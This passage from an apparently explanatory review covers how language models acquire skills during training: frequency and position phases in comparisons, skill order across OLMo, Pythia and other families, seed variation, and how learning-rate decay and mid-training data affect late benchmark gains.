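| 1% | the same | no separate phase | within the first 1,000 steps |

More practice sentences made the model learn the correct comparison earlier. With enough of them, it skipped the phase of choosing by position, so models don't have to go through that phase to learn the comparison. The practice sentences had little effect on the frequency phase.

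To find out what affected the frequency phase, the researchers changed how often each country appeared. In the natural text, China appears about 65 times as often as Luxembourg. When the researchers selected passages so that all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. It almost disappeared when they also balanced the practice sentences, and the correct comparison developed earliest and most strongly in that condition. Comparisons of countries' economic output showed the same order of phases.

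These experiments are good evidence that the training data can cause a phase to appear or disappear, because Chan and colleagues changed the data and trained new models. However, the balanced text also covered different topics, with fewer passages about the United States and more about small countries, and the team acknowledges that it could not control for this.

It is less certain that the small models learned to compare areas. The test used the same countries and the same sentence as the practice data, so a model could have memorized the answer for each pair. The 215 countries and territories make about 23,000 pairs. If each practice sentence is about 20 tokens long, the 0.1% mixture could hold about 55,000 sentences, enough to cover every pair, though pairs appear at uneven frequencies and some rare ones would be left out. The 0.01% mixture could hold only about 5,500, so the apparent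 threshold between the two mixtures could partly reflect how many pairs the model had been shown. Chan and colleagues ran a separate check with a fifth of the pairs held out, but the main experiments do not distinguish memorizing pairs from learning a general comparison.

### The same phases in OLMo 2

The team then applied the regression to 26 checkpoints each of OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, which had received no added practice sentences. On the question of which country is larger, all four models started with frequency and then moved to position. Only the two largest went on to choose by true area:

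| Model | When true area begins to determine choices |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B and 7B | not during the first stage of pretraining |
| OLMo 2 13B | about 1 trillion tokens |
| OLMo 2 32B | about 400 billion tokens |

The larger model therefore reached that point with less than half as much text. Both timings are approximate because the team tested checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 10,000, then at increasingly wide intervals.

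Chan and colleagues also tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine comparisons, including people's birth years and properties of films, universities and US states. One version of each comparison asked for the larger item and another asked for the smaller. At the first available checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency dominated in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. A model with partial knowledge of the answers would not behave that way, so the result strongly supports a real frequency phase.

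The phase in which frequency dominates begins before OLMo 2's first public checkpoint. The team repeated the first 1,000 training steps of the 1-billion-parameter model and found that frequency already dominated most of the nine comparisons within 200 steps. Pythia's general predictions also depend most on word frequency at around that time, though steps in the two runs are not directly equivalent. Not every comparison went through all three phases, and the 32-billion-parameter model never learned some of the comparisons, but the phases that appeared mostly followed the same order.

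Chan and colleagues say that the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models lacked the capacity for the task. That is plausible, and other experiments have found sharp thresholds that determine which facts a model of a given size will learn. But a model that keeps naming the first option may have learned the areas and fail to use them in this kind of question. A small adapter greatly raised the score of an OLMo 2 7B checkpoint on another multiple-choice test, so the comparison is worth repeating with one. The comparison also had only one run at each size.

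All the causal evidence comes from the models with 163 million parameters. The order of the phases in OLMo 2 matches those experiments, but nobody retrained a large model with more balanced text or more comparisons to see whether the timing of the phases changed.

### Adding methods and switching between them

Pythia 6.9B seems to learn arithmetic on short numbers mostly by accumulating heuristics. It gains them throughout training, and the same kind of neurons explains its correct answers early and late. The comparison task fits the idea of one method replacing another much better than arithmetic does, because the models' choices come to follow a different rule. But the old method still had some effect at the end of training, when the 163-million-parameter models did better on pairs in which the correct country was also the more frequent one.

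Average accuracy can hide a model's switch from naming the more frequent country to naming the first one. If the logarithms of frequency and area followed bell curves with the correlation that Chan and colleagues found, always naming the more frequent country would be right about 71% of the time when the question asks for the larger country and 29% of the time when it asks for the smaller. Always naming the first country would be right half the time on both questions, provided that each pair appears in both orders. A model that made this switch would get worse at picking the larger country and better at picking the smaller, while its average stayed at 50%. A researcher who looked only at the average might assume that the model was learning nothing about the task.

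Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons to see what the answers depended on, while Chan and colleagues inferred the method from the answers. Removing components from OLMo 2 32B checkpoints saved just before and after 400 billion tokens could show whether the model builds a new mechanism for comparison at that point or begins to rely on one that had been forming for some time.

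## How consistent the timing is across model sizes, random seeds and data

When researchers report that two models learn alike, they may mean that the models learn skills in the same order, at the same step or token count, at the same loss, or equally suddenly. Two models can match in any one of these ways without matching in the others.

The invented figures below compare a small model, X, with a large one, Y. The date is when a model first reaches 80% accuracy on a skill, and the rise is the number of tokens the model needs to go from 20% to 80%.

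| Skill | X: date | X: loss | X: rise | Y: date | Y: loss | Y: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 10 billion tokens | 3.0 | 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | 3.0 | 2 billion |
| Plurals | 60 billion | 2.6 | 40 billion | 20 billion | 2.6 | 3 billion |
| Capitals | 200 billion | 2.4 | 150 billion | 60 billion | 2.2 | 50 billion |

X and Y learn the skills in the same order, but Y needs only about a third as many tokens. The two models have the same loss as each other when they learn copying, and again when they learn plurals, but their losses differ when they learn capitals. Y learns plurals suddenly, while X learns them gradually.

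Researchers usually measure agreement in order with Spearman's rank correlation. They number each model's skills from first to last and calculate

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a skill's two ranks and n is the number of skills. For X and Y, ρ is 1. If Y had learned capitals before plurals, the differences would be 0, 1 and 1, and ρ would be 0.5.

### One order across four model families

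*What do Language Models Learn and When?* is the broadest test of the order in which models acquire skills. It proposes an "Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis", that models acquire skills in a stable order, with composite skills coming after their component skills. The study used 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a capital, and 38 tasks that chain simple operations together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

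The models come from the OLMo 2, Olmo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families and have 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The study lists nine models, but its main comparison includes a tenth, Pythia 2.8B, so it covers 45 pairs of models. With a threshold of 80% accuracy, the rank correlations between pairs range from 0.64 to 0.93 and average 0.81. Copying and simple pronoun questions came early in every model, followed by changing letters to upper or lower case, then word forms, then translation and harder tasks.

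The order in which models acquired skills was similar despite large differences in training data. The orders for Amber, trained mostly on ordinary text, and Crystal, trained on a code-heavy mixture, correlate at 0.87. Differences in ability seem to matter more. OLMo 2 1B correlates at 0.92 with Pythia 1.4B, a model of similar size from another family, but at only 0.72 with OLMo 2 13B.

The dates are coarse, so some of the learned skills share the same date. The study reports that checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over its longest span, 1 trillion tokens, would be 50 billion apart.

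Ties at the other end are a bigger problem. All the tasks a model has not learned by the end tie for last place, so two models that fail the same tasks automatically agree about them. If two models learn the same 45 tasks out of 90 in unrelated orders and fail the other 45, their rank correlation is still 0.86. If they learn 60 and fail 30, it is 0.69. A mean of 0.81 could therefore come in large part from agreement about which tasks are too hard, and less from agreement about when models learn the rest. Comparing only tasks that both models learned would separate the two kinds of agreement.

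The result also depends on how the study defines the date. The table gives correlations for the 36 pairs among the nine listed models.

| Rule for the date | Mean ρ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reaches 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Reaches 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Reaches half of its own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Reaches 80% of its own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

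As the study points out, relative thresholds give weak models dates that are too early. But they also give dates to many tasks that would otherwise tie for last place, so the drop is what one would expect if those ties had inflated the other figures. The study supports a shared ranking from easy to hard tasks, but it is weaker evidence that models learn tasks of similar difficulty in the same order.

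### Parts before combinations

A composite task appeared no earlier than the tasks it combines in 54 of 76 comparisons (71%). It appeared before one of its two parts in 19 comparisons and before both in three. If a composite and its parts appeared in random order without ties, the composite would come last a third of the time and first a third of the time, so 71% is well above chance.

When a composite skill appears after the simpler ones, it need not mean that the model builds it out of them. Under exact-match scoring, an error on either part makes the whole answer wrong. If a model translates 85% of words correctly and capitalizes 90% correctly, and the errors are independent, it gets about 77% of the combined answers right. With a threshold of 80%, it would pass both parts and fail the composite, even if combining them required no further learning. Ties also count as following the predicted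 order.

All three cases in which a composite came before both parts involve finding a first letter. Some of these tasks may have a shortcut. For example, a model asked for the first letter of the English translation of "hola" can answer correctly by giving the first letter of the Spanish word, because "hello" also starts with "h".

### Predicting a learning curve from other tasks

The study also tested whether tasks that a model represents similarly have similar learning curves. For each task, it calculated a function vector, in most models the average activations at the end of the prompt, over prompts that the model answered correctly. It then measured how similar the vectors v for two tasks i and j were:

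similarity = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The study predicted the curve for a composite task by combining the curves of the other tasks, using weights that depend on these similarities. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for a translation task and 0.3 for a capitalization task. If the model's accuracy on them is 60% and 90% at some checkpoint, the predicted accuracy on the composite is 69%.

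Across 26 composite tasks, the predictions had an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and an average error of 7 to 20 percentage points. In OLMo 2 7B, R² was 0.99 for translating French into English capitals but only 0.51 for English into French capitals. Predictions made from simple tasks alone had an average error 13.5 points higher. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from including other composite tasks.

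R² here is a squared correlation, so a curve with the right shape scores well even if it is too high or too low. Most learning curves rise, so the plain average of the other curves might also score fairly well and would be a useful baseline. The method reconstructs how the model learned a task rather than forecasting it, because a function vector requires correct answers, and the model must therefore already be able to do the task at the checkpoint that supplies the vector.

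### Similar token counts within Pythia

A shared order says nothing about whether models learn a skill after the same amount of text. For some simple skills in Pythia, they roughly do. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four tasks:

- choosing "Mary" over "John" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" (indirect object identification)
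- choosing a pronoun that fits a name
- matching a verb to its subject
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32

On each task, larger models learned faster only up to a certain size. For pronouns, every model larger than 70 million parameters learned at about the same rate. For indirect objects, the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion learned fastest, and the two largest learned at a rate closer to the 160-million model's. Pythia's larger models have lower peak learning rates, which could explain this slowdown.

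Tigges and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each skill in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of a model's performance on a task, here at least 80%. In every model that learned the indirect-object task, the attention heads that copy the right name formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, as or just before the model's answers improved.

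Some of those heads later stopped doing the job, though performance stayed level. In Pythia 160M, one head began copying names at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which helps continue sequences by making "12" more likely after "11", faded near the end of training while a different head took over.

To see whether the method had changed along with the heads, the team first worked it out in the finished 160-million model. It has three steps:

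1. Induction heads, and in some models heads that detect duplicates, register that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Another group of heads uses this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-copying heads then copy "Mary", while other heads lower the score of the repeated name.

For each step, the team disabled the relevant heads and compared the damage with the damage from disabling everything that could have affected the next step:

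importance = effect of disabling these heads / effect of disabling all possible inputs

Once the circuit had formed, the importance of each step stayed fairly constant, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The same was true in models up to 2.8 billion parameters. The test could have missed a different method, because it included only heads that played the expected roles at each checkpoint. But if the model had switched methods, these heads should have become much less important, and they did not.

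These tasks are easy enough for small models, and the team warns that harder ones may be solvable by several methods. Every Pythia model also trained on the same text in the same order, so the similar token counts could come from the data. These counts do not carry over well to other model families. Olmo 3 needed about ten times as many tokens as Pythia for its word forms to level off. Model size matters more for harder skills. For example, only the two largest OLMo 2 models learned the country comparisons in the first stage of pretraining.

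### Models with the same loss

If large models learn faster, comparing models at equal loss might remove the difference in timing. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) provided early support for this, using six OPT models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The study measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.4 is a perplexity of about 11.

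The team fitted a line to the perplexity of each predicted token over the rest of training and sorted the tokens by whether their perplexity was still falling, rising or staying level. Models with the same overall perplexity showed similar trends on the same tokens, whatever their size. When a token's perplexity rose in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, it often rose and then fell in larger ones, as if the small model had stopped partway along the same path. Overall perplexity also predicted accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size.

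*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reached a similar conclusion. It also found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold that was the same for all of those tasks.

Later work has shown that models with the same loss can have different skills. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained 254-million-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of web text. Three of the models were trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial symbols before the web text. The team tested the models on 17 of the tasks from *What do Language Models Learn and When?*.

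| Training before web text | Final perplexity | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Matching brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The last two models have the same perplexity but differ by 7 points in accuracy. The model that began with logic also needed 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the ordinary model to reach a mean accuracy of 80%, a reduction far larger than the extra symbolic training. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with symbolic training had reached 80%. On BLiMP, all four models levelled off at about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens, so early training on logic changed the timing of some skills much more than others.

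The older finding that models with the same loss have similar abilities holds best for models that differ mainly in size, such as the OPT models, which shared their training text and tokenizer. Loss averages over many kinds of prediction, so two models trained differently can reach the same loss with different strengths. For example, a BERT model trained with suppressed attention between grammatically linked words had worse grammar than an ordinary one at the same loss.

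### Ten runs at each size

The PolyPythias include ten runs at each size, which show how much chance contributes to differences between models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average benchmark scores followed much the same curve in nearly all runs of a given size. The n-gram phases also occurred in the same order in every model tested, and grammar scores soon became very similar across seeds.

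The runs agreed much less about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

κ measures agreement beyond chance. If two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of four-option questions, and would agree on 25% by chance, κ is 0.5. On two science benchmarks, κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak probably came from runs making the same mistakes before any of them could answer the questions reliably. At the end of training, two runs could have nearly the same score even though each correctly answered many questions that the other got wrong.

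The team also looked for phases in the weights. They summarized each checkpoint with statistics such as the size and spread of its weights, then fitted a model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. In the 70-million-parameter runs, the four changes of state came at about steps 6,000, 28,000, 58,000 and 94,000, with standard deviations of 600 to 3,300 steps. The runs agree closely, but these states describe the weights rather than skills, and the shared learning-rate schedule could account for some of the agreement.

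The 410-million-parameter runs were less regular. Two of the ten, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy, and they were the only outliers among the 50 runs. Long before their scores dropped, their weights had entered one of the states too early and had not moved on to the next as usual. Even without these two runs, the first change of state came at about step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps.

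The sequence of states could identify the two failed runs afterwards, but predicting final accuracy reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. Stopping a bad run at that point would save little training. Timing estimates that use all ten 410-million-parameter runs include the two failed ones, so a median is safer than a mean.

### Skills that only some runs learn

The random seed can determine whether a model learns a skill at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that added them badly.

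The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but a researcher with one run per size would probably see a jump. Suppose successful runs score 90%, the others score 0%, and the share of successes at four sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average scores would be 18%, 36%, 54% and 72%, but single runs might score 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%. With other seeds, the jump could come at a different size.

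The scores still formed two clusters when the team replaced exact match with the highest surprisal of any token in the answer, so exact-match scoring did not create the two groups. The smallest models never succeeded, so the skill required a minimum size, but that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues found similar splits on a language task. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct in English, or move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. They then used new sentences to test which rule each model had learned. With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

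For a larger model, researchers reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B with 80 different seeds and trained each copy further on news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the text, only some runs learned to answer in the required format, but all of them did when the share was above 20%. The loss on the training text varied smoothly across the 80 seeds without forming groups, so runs with similar loss could differ completely on the skill.

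These experiments measured models at the end of training, so they do not show when anything happened during a run. Resetting a finished model is also a rough substitute for pretraining it many times. The experiments do show that one run can be a poor guide to what models of that size usually learn.

### Why a stable order can have random dates

Skills seem to appear in a stable order across models, yet Pythia runs that differ only in their seed can begin solving the same copying prompt at widely different training steps. Both can be true if the differences in timing between skills are large compared with those between seeds.

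Suppose three skills have normally distributed dates that vary independently:

| Skill | Average date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | step 10,000 | 3,000 steps |
| B | step 60,000 | 10,000 steps |
| C | step 65,000 | 10,000 steps |

Virtually every run learns A before B, although the point at which runs learn B can easily vary by 20,000 steps or more. But only about 64% of runs learn B before C. A list of tasks ranging from copying a string to three-step arithmetic contains many pairs like A and B, so the rank correlation between runs will be high even if neighbouring skills often swap places.

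Averaging over hundreds of questions also makes benchmark scores more consistent across runs. A run that learns some questions late will probably learn others early, so the score follows nearly the same curve in every run even when the runs differ on individual questions, as they do in the PolyPythias.

The choice of test also affects how random the timing looks. Tigges and colleagues averaged results across 70 indirect-object prompts and checked only whether the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. Pythia 160M passed that test, but most runs near that size failed a stricter test that used a single prompt and required the right name to be the most probable token.

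Agreement on how suddenly skills appear is the hardest to establish, because averaging over runs can hide jumps, as averaging over questions can. The checkpoints in the 91-task comparison were also too far apart to detect jumps. Running those tasks on every checkpoint of the ten 410-million-parameter Pythia runs would measure the order in which skills appear, how much their timing varies between runs, and how suddenly they appear, though only for skills that a model of that size can learn.

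## Late gains from lower learning rates and mid-training data

At the end of its first training stage, OLMo 2 7B solved 24.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems. After a mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens, it solved 67.5%. The falling learning rate, the new training text and the averaging of three runs can each raise a score without a sudden change in the model. The gain may therefore not show a skill forming abruptly, even though it takes up little more than the last 1% of training on a plot of the whole run.

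### How a lower learning rate cuts the loss

A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show the effect of the learning rate. Let the loss be w²/2, so the best value of w is 0 and the slope of the loss is w. Training estimates this slope from one batch at a time, so each estimate has a random error ε with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². With learning rate η, one step gives

new w = w − η(w + ε) = (1 − η)w − ηε

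At first the weight moves steadily towards zero. Once it is close, the errors push it away about as strongly as the slope pulls it back, and it keeps wobbling around the minimum. The variance V of the wobble then stays the same from one step to the next:

V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ²

so V = ησ²/(2 − η). The average loss is V/2, and since the lowest possible loss here is zero, all of it is excess:

excess loss = ησ²/(4 − 2η) ≈ ησ²/4 for small η

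With σ = 1, the excess loss is 0.0263 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at 0.01, so a tenfold cut removes about nine tenths of it. The loss also drops quickly after the cut, halving its distance to the new level about every 35 steps. The weight's average position was already at the minimum, so the loss drops only because the weight now fluctuates less around it.

Starting with the low rate would be slower. Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η, so reducing that distance to a hundredth of its initial value takes about 44 steps at a rate of 0.1 and about 460 at 0.01.

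The wobble affects test answers too. Suppose a model answers a question correctly whenever some margin is positive, and the wobble makes that margin vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 2. The model is then right at 69% of checkpoints. Cutting the learning rate tenfold reduces the standard deviation to 0.63, which raises that share to 94%. For a question with an average margin of −1, the same cut lowers the share from 31% to 6%. Lowering the rate therefore helps most on a test where the model already tends to answer correctly.

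Experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model support this. Walsh and colleagues trained it at four peak learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.0012. The higher rates gave a lower loss early in training, but the lower rates gave a lower loss later. The team then took each run's checkpoint at 300 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero over another 50 billion. The four training losses ended up almost equal, and average scores on nine multiple-choice tests ranged only from 62.5 to 64.1. The runs with the higher loss had learned about as much as the others, but their higher learning rates had kept the loss up. Checkpoints saved at different learning rates are therefore hard to compare directly.

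The one-weight model omits most of the complications of real training. A language model's loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. If the loss is hw²/2, the excess loss from noise is still about ησ²/4, but the distance to the minimum is multiplied by 1 − ηh at each step. In a flat direction h is tiny, so cutting the rate too early nearly stops progress there. Real optimizers also rescale the updates, and both the noise and the shape of the loss change during training. Most importantly, the one-weight model has no separate skills, so it can't predict which test scores will rise. The nine-tenths figure applies only to the excess loss from noise, which is a small part of a language model's loss.

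### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

The learning-rate schedule determines when this gain appears. A cosine schedule lowers the rate through most of the run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the rate at its peak after the warm-up, then lowers it steeply in a short final phase called the cooldown. The table omits the warm-up and compares a cosine schedule that ends at 10% of the peak rate with a warmup-stable-decay schedule that falls to zero over the last tenth of training.

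| Training completed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, rate as share of peak | 87% | 55% | 23% | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| Warmup-stable-decay, rate as share of peak | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

In the one-weight model, the excess loss is roughly proportional to the learning rate. The cosine run's excess loss would therefore fall by nearly half by the midpoint of training, while all of the other run's would disappear in the last tenth. The same skill could seem to improve gradually under the cosine schedule and jump under the other.

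OLMo 2 7B falls between the two. Its cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate to about a fifth of its peak by the end of the first stage, and mid-training then lowered it to zero. Some of the gain from lowering the rate had therefore appeared gradually before mid-training began.

The learning-rate schedule also affects how much a model learns from the text it sees last. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, with a small set of mathematical web pages at the end. A model whose rate fell only over the last 10% of training learned these pages as well as a model whose rate fell throughout training would have learned from 28 times as many. The likely reason is that a rate that falls throughout training is almost zero by the time the model sees the mathematics. With 1% of training left, a linear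 fall over the whole run leaves 1% of the peak rate, while a fall over the last tenth leaves 10%. The 28-fold difference therefore applies to learning new text late in training, not to the schedules in general. The comparison uses only loss, because models this small scored no better than chance on benchmarks.

### What the new data added in OLMo 2

The 50-billion-token mixture for OLMo 2 7B was 47% filtered web pages, 21% mathematics, 17% instructions with answers from the FLAN collection, 7% Wikipedia and Wikibooks, 6% academic papers and 2% questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The mathematics was mostly synthetic and included the GSM8K training problems, new problems modelled on them, and about 11 million tokens of basic calculations such as "77 * 14 = 1078". The larger models used similar mixtures of 100 and 300 billion tokens.

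The table gives scores before and after mid-training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and DROP tests reading comprehension.

| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.3 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 56.2 → 78.8 |
| DROP | 25.1 → 34.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 57.2 → 74.3 |
| MMLU | 26.9 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 72.9 → 74.9 |
| HellaSwag | 69.5 after 67.5 | 81.3 → 83.8 | 84.8 → 86.4 | 84.2 → 89.7 |

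Ai2 did not average several runs for the 1-billion-parameter model, so its jump on GSM8K must come from the data, the learning rate or both. Walsh and colleagues partly separated the two by training one 7-billion-parameter checkpoint further on different data mixtures. Each continuation lasted 50 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero.

| Data for the continuation | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with written answers | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
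|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Same mixture as before | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better web pages and more reference text | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web pages and instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Better web pages and mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| Better web pages, mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

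Continued training on the old data raised multiple-choice scores by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 for the fullest mixture, so most of that gain did not require new text. The old data did not help on word problems. The GSM8K sample has 200 questions, so the drop from 28.5 to 27.0 is a difference of three questions, and even the gap between 52.0 and 46.5 could be due to chance.

The fourth row is the most surprising, because the score on word problems rose by 17.5 points even though the mixture had no mathematical sources. The instruction data may contain some word problems, or the model may have learned to work through a question and give an answer in the expected form. In the second case, much of the late gain would come from using arithmetic the model had already learned, as Pythia gradually learns it during ordinary pretraining.

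An even shorter run of 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics, raised the same model's score further, to 63.5 on the sample. The run made up about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on by then. It seems unlikely that so little text taught the model from scratch how to read a problem, plan the steps and calculate, so it probably had most of those abilities already.

Averaging the weights of several runs had a smaller effect. For six mixtures, the team compared a model averaged from three runs with the best of the three. Averaging added 0.3 to 2 points on the multiple-choice tests, but on the GSM8K sample its effect ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 17.5.

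### The broader mixture in Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, Ai2 added code and reasoning traces to the mid-training data. About a third of the 100 billion tokens came from web pages and academic documents, a fifth was mathematics and another fifth was code. Question-and-answer data made up 14%, reasoning traces 8% and instructions 6%.

Ettinger and colleagues chose the data sources with short trial runs. Most runs used 10 billion tokens, half of them from web text. One trial used the mathematics data from OLMo 2 and raised a pretrained checkpoint's GSM8K score by 38.2 points and its score on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, by 10.4. Another used mathematical web pages rewritten by a language model and raised the GSM8K score by 27.4 points and the MATH score by 18.5. These gains include the effect of the falling learning rate.

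Comparing different mixtures removes most of that effect. The table shows three runs, each with 100 billion tokens of mid-training.

| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning traces | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 |
| No question-and-answer data or instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 |

The choice of data changed mathematics scores by about 30 points. It also lowered the second model's score on written answers by 7 points compared with the final mixture. If a skill seems to emerge or decline late in a run, a change of data may therefore be the cause.

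Other developers have adopted this recipe, so their checkpoints raise the same problem of interpretation. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on three versions of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture while lowering the learning rate linearly, then averaging the three resulting models.

### Why the largest Llama 3 model did not gain

New data at the end of pretraining does not always help. In 2024, Meta reported that annealing Llama 3 8B on the GSM8K and MATH training problems raised its scores on the validation problems by 24.0% and 6.4%, but that the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. Meta suggested that the larger model could already reason well and learn from examples in the prompt, so it did not need training on similar problems.

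The OLMo 2 results partly support this explanation. The gain on GSM8K shrank from 43 points at 7 billion parameters to 23 points at 32 billion, as the starting score rose.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, offer another explanation, based on when in its schedule a model trains on the new data. They take a finished model and measure its loss again on every batch from its own training, in the original order:

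re-evaluation loss at step t = loss of the finished model on the batch from step t

A low point on this curve marks text that the model retained well. Its position depends largely on the learning rate and on weight decay, a setting λ that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Because of this shrinking, the finished weights are a weighted sum of all the updates, and update i counts in proportion to

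ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where T is the last step. The first factor is small if the rate was low at the time, and the others reduce the effect of early updates. Suppose the rate drops to 1% of its peak at some step. An update just before the drop then counts about 100 times as much as one just after it. The full method also discounts early updates because the rest of the model has changed since then.

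Bergsma and colleagues tested this on models with 610 million parameters and a learning rate that dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. They trained ten models, each on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mixture rich in code, and put the code mixture in a different tenth of the run for each model. The model that did best on code had trained on the code mixture before the drop, where the re-evaluation curve was lowest, even though loss on new text fell fastest after the drop.

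A low learning rate thus removes noise from what a model has learned, but it also limits what the model can learn from new text. If the rate was already too low when Llama 3 405B trained on the practice problems, they would have had little effect even if the model needed them. Both explanations could be right. The timing explanation was fitted to a known result and comes from work on models at least 100 times smaller than Llama 3 405B. Training Llama 3 405B on the same problems at a higher rate would help decide between the explanations, but it would be very expensive.

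### Test formats and leaked questions

Mid-training data often resembles the tests, so a model's score may rise because it learns how to present an answer. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (October 2026) report an extreme case in *Closing the Loop*. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model, which passes each token through the same block of layers four times, scored 35.3 on GSM8K after 210 billion tokens of pretraining and 83.3 after another 100 billion of mid-training on instructions and responses.

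The team tested the first checkpoint with five worked examples in plain text and the second with no examples in a chat format, a difference they acknowledge. Mid-training had also given the second model extensive practice responding to instructions. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects changes in both the model and the test. Testing both checkpoints with both kinds of prompt would show how much each change contributes, although the earlier checkpoint might do badly in a chat format it had never learned. Similarly, small adapters have shown that other checkpoints could do tasks they failed when prompted. On MMLU, with five examples, the same model gained about nine points.

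Data format can have a large effect. In one short OLMo 2 trial, Walsh and colleagues used synthetic word problems with solutions in code, and the score on the GSM8K sample fell from 28.5 to 25.0. When they rewrote the solutions as ordinary explanations, the score rose to 65.5. The rewritten version also had twice as many tokens and more explicit reasoning, so format may not account for the whole difference.

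In a trial for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a model on data containing the special markers that separate turns in a chat, and its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. The model produced these markers during the test, which mostly broke the software that extracts its answers. With the same chat layout in ordinary text, it scored 46. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the model had suddenly lost its ability to do arithmetic.

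Test questions can also leak into the training data (contamination). The Olmo 3 team measured the effect by running mid-training with and without the leaked material. Removing it lowered scores on some tests, including DROP and the MATH problems. For DROP, however, the team had also removed more than 60,000 legitimate training examples, which may explain part of the decline. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it without the leaked copies. The team attributes this to the leaked questions having a different format from the test, an explanation it takes from the developers of another open model. Finding test questions in the training data is therefore a reason to distrust a late gain, but it does not establish that they caused it.

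### Separating the learning rate from the data

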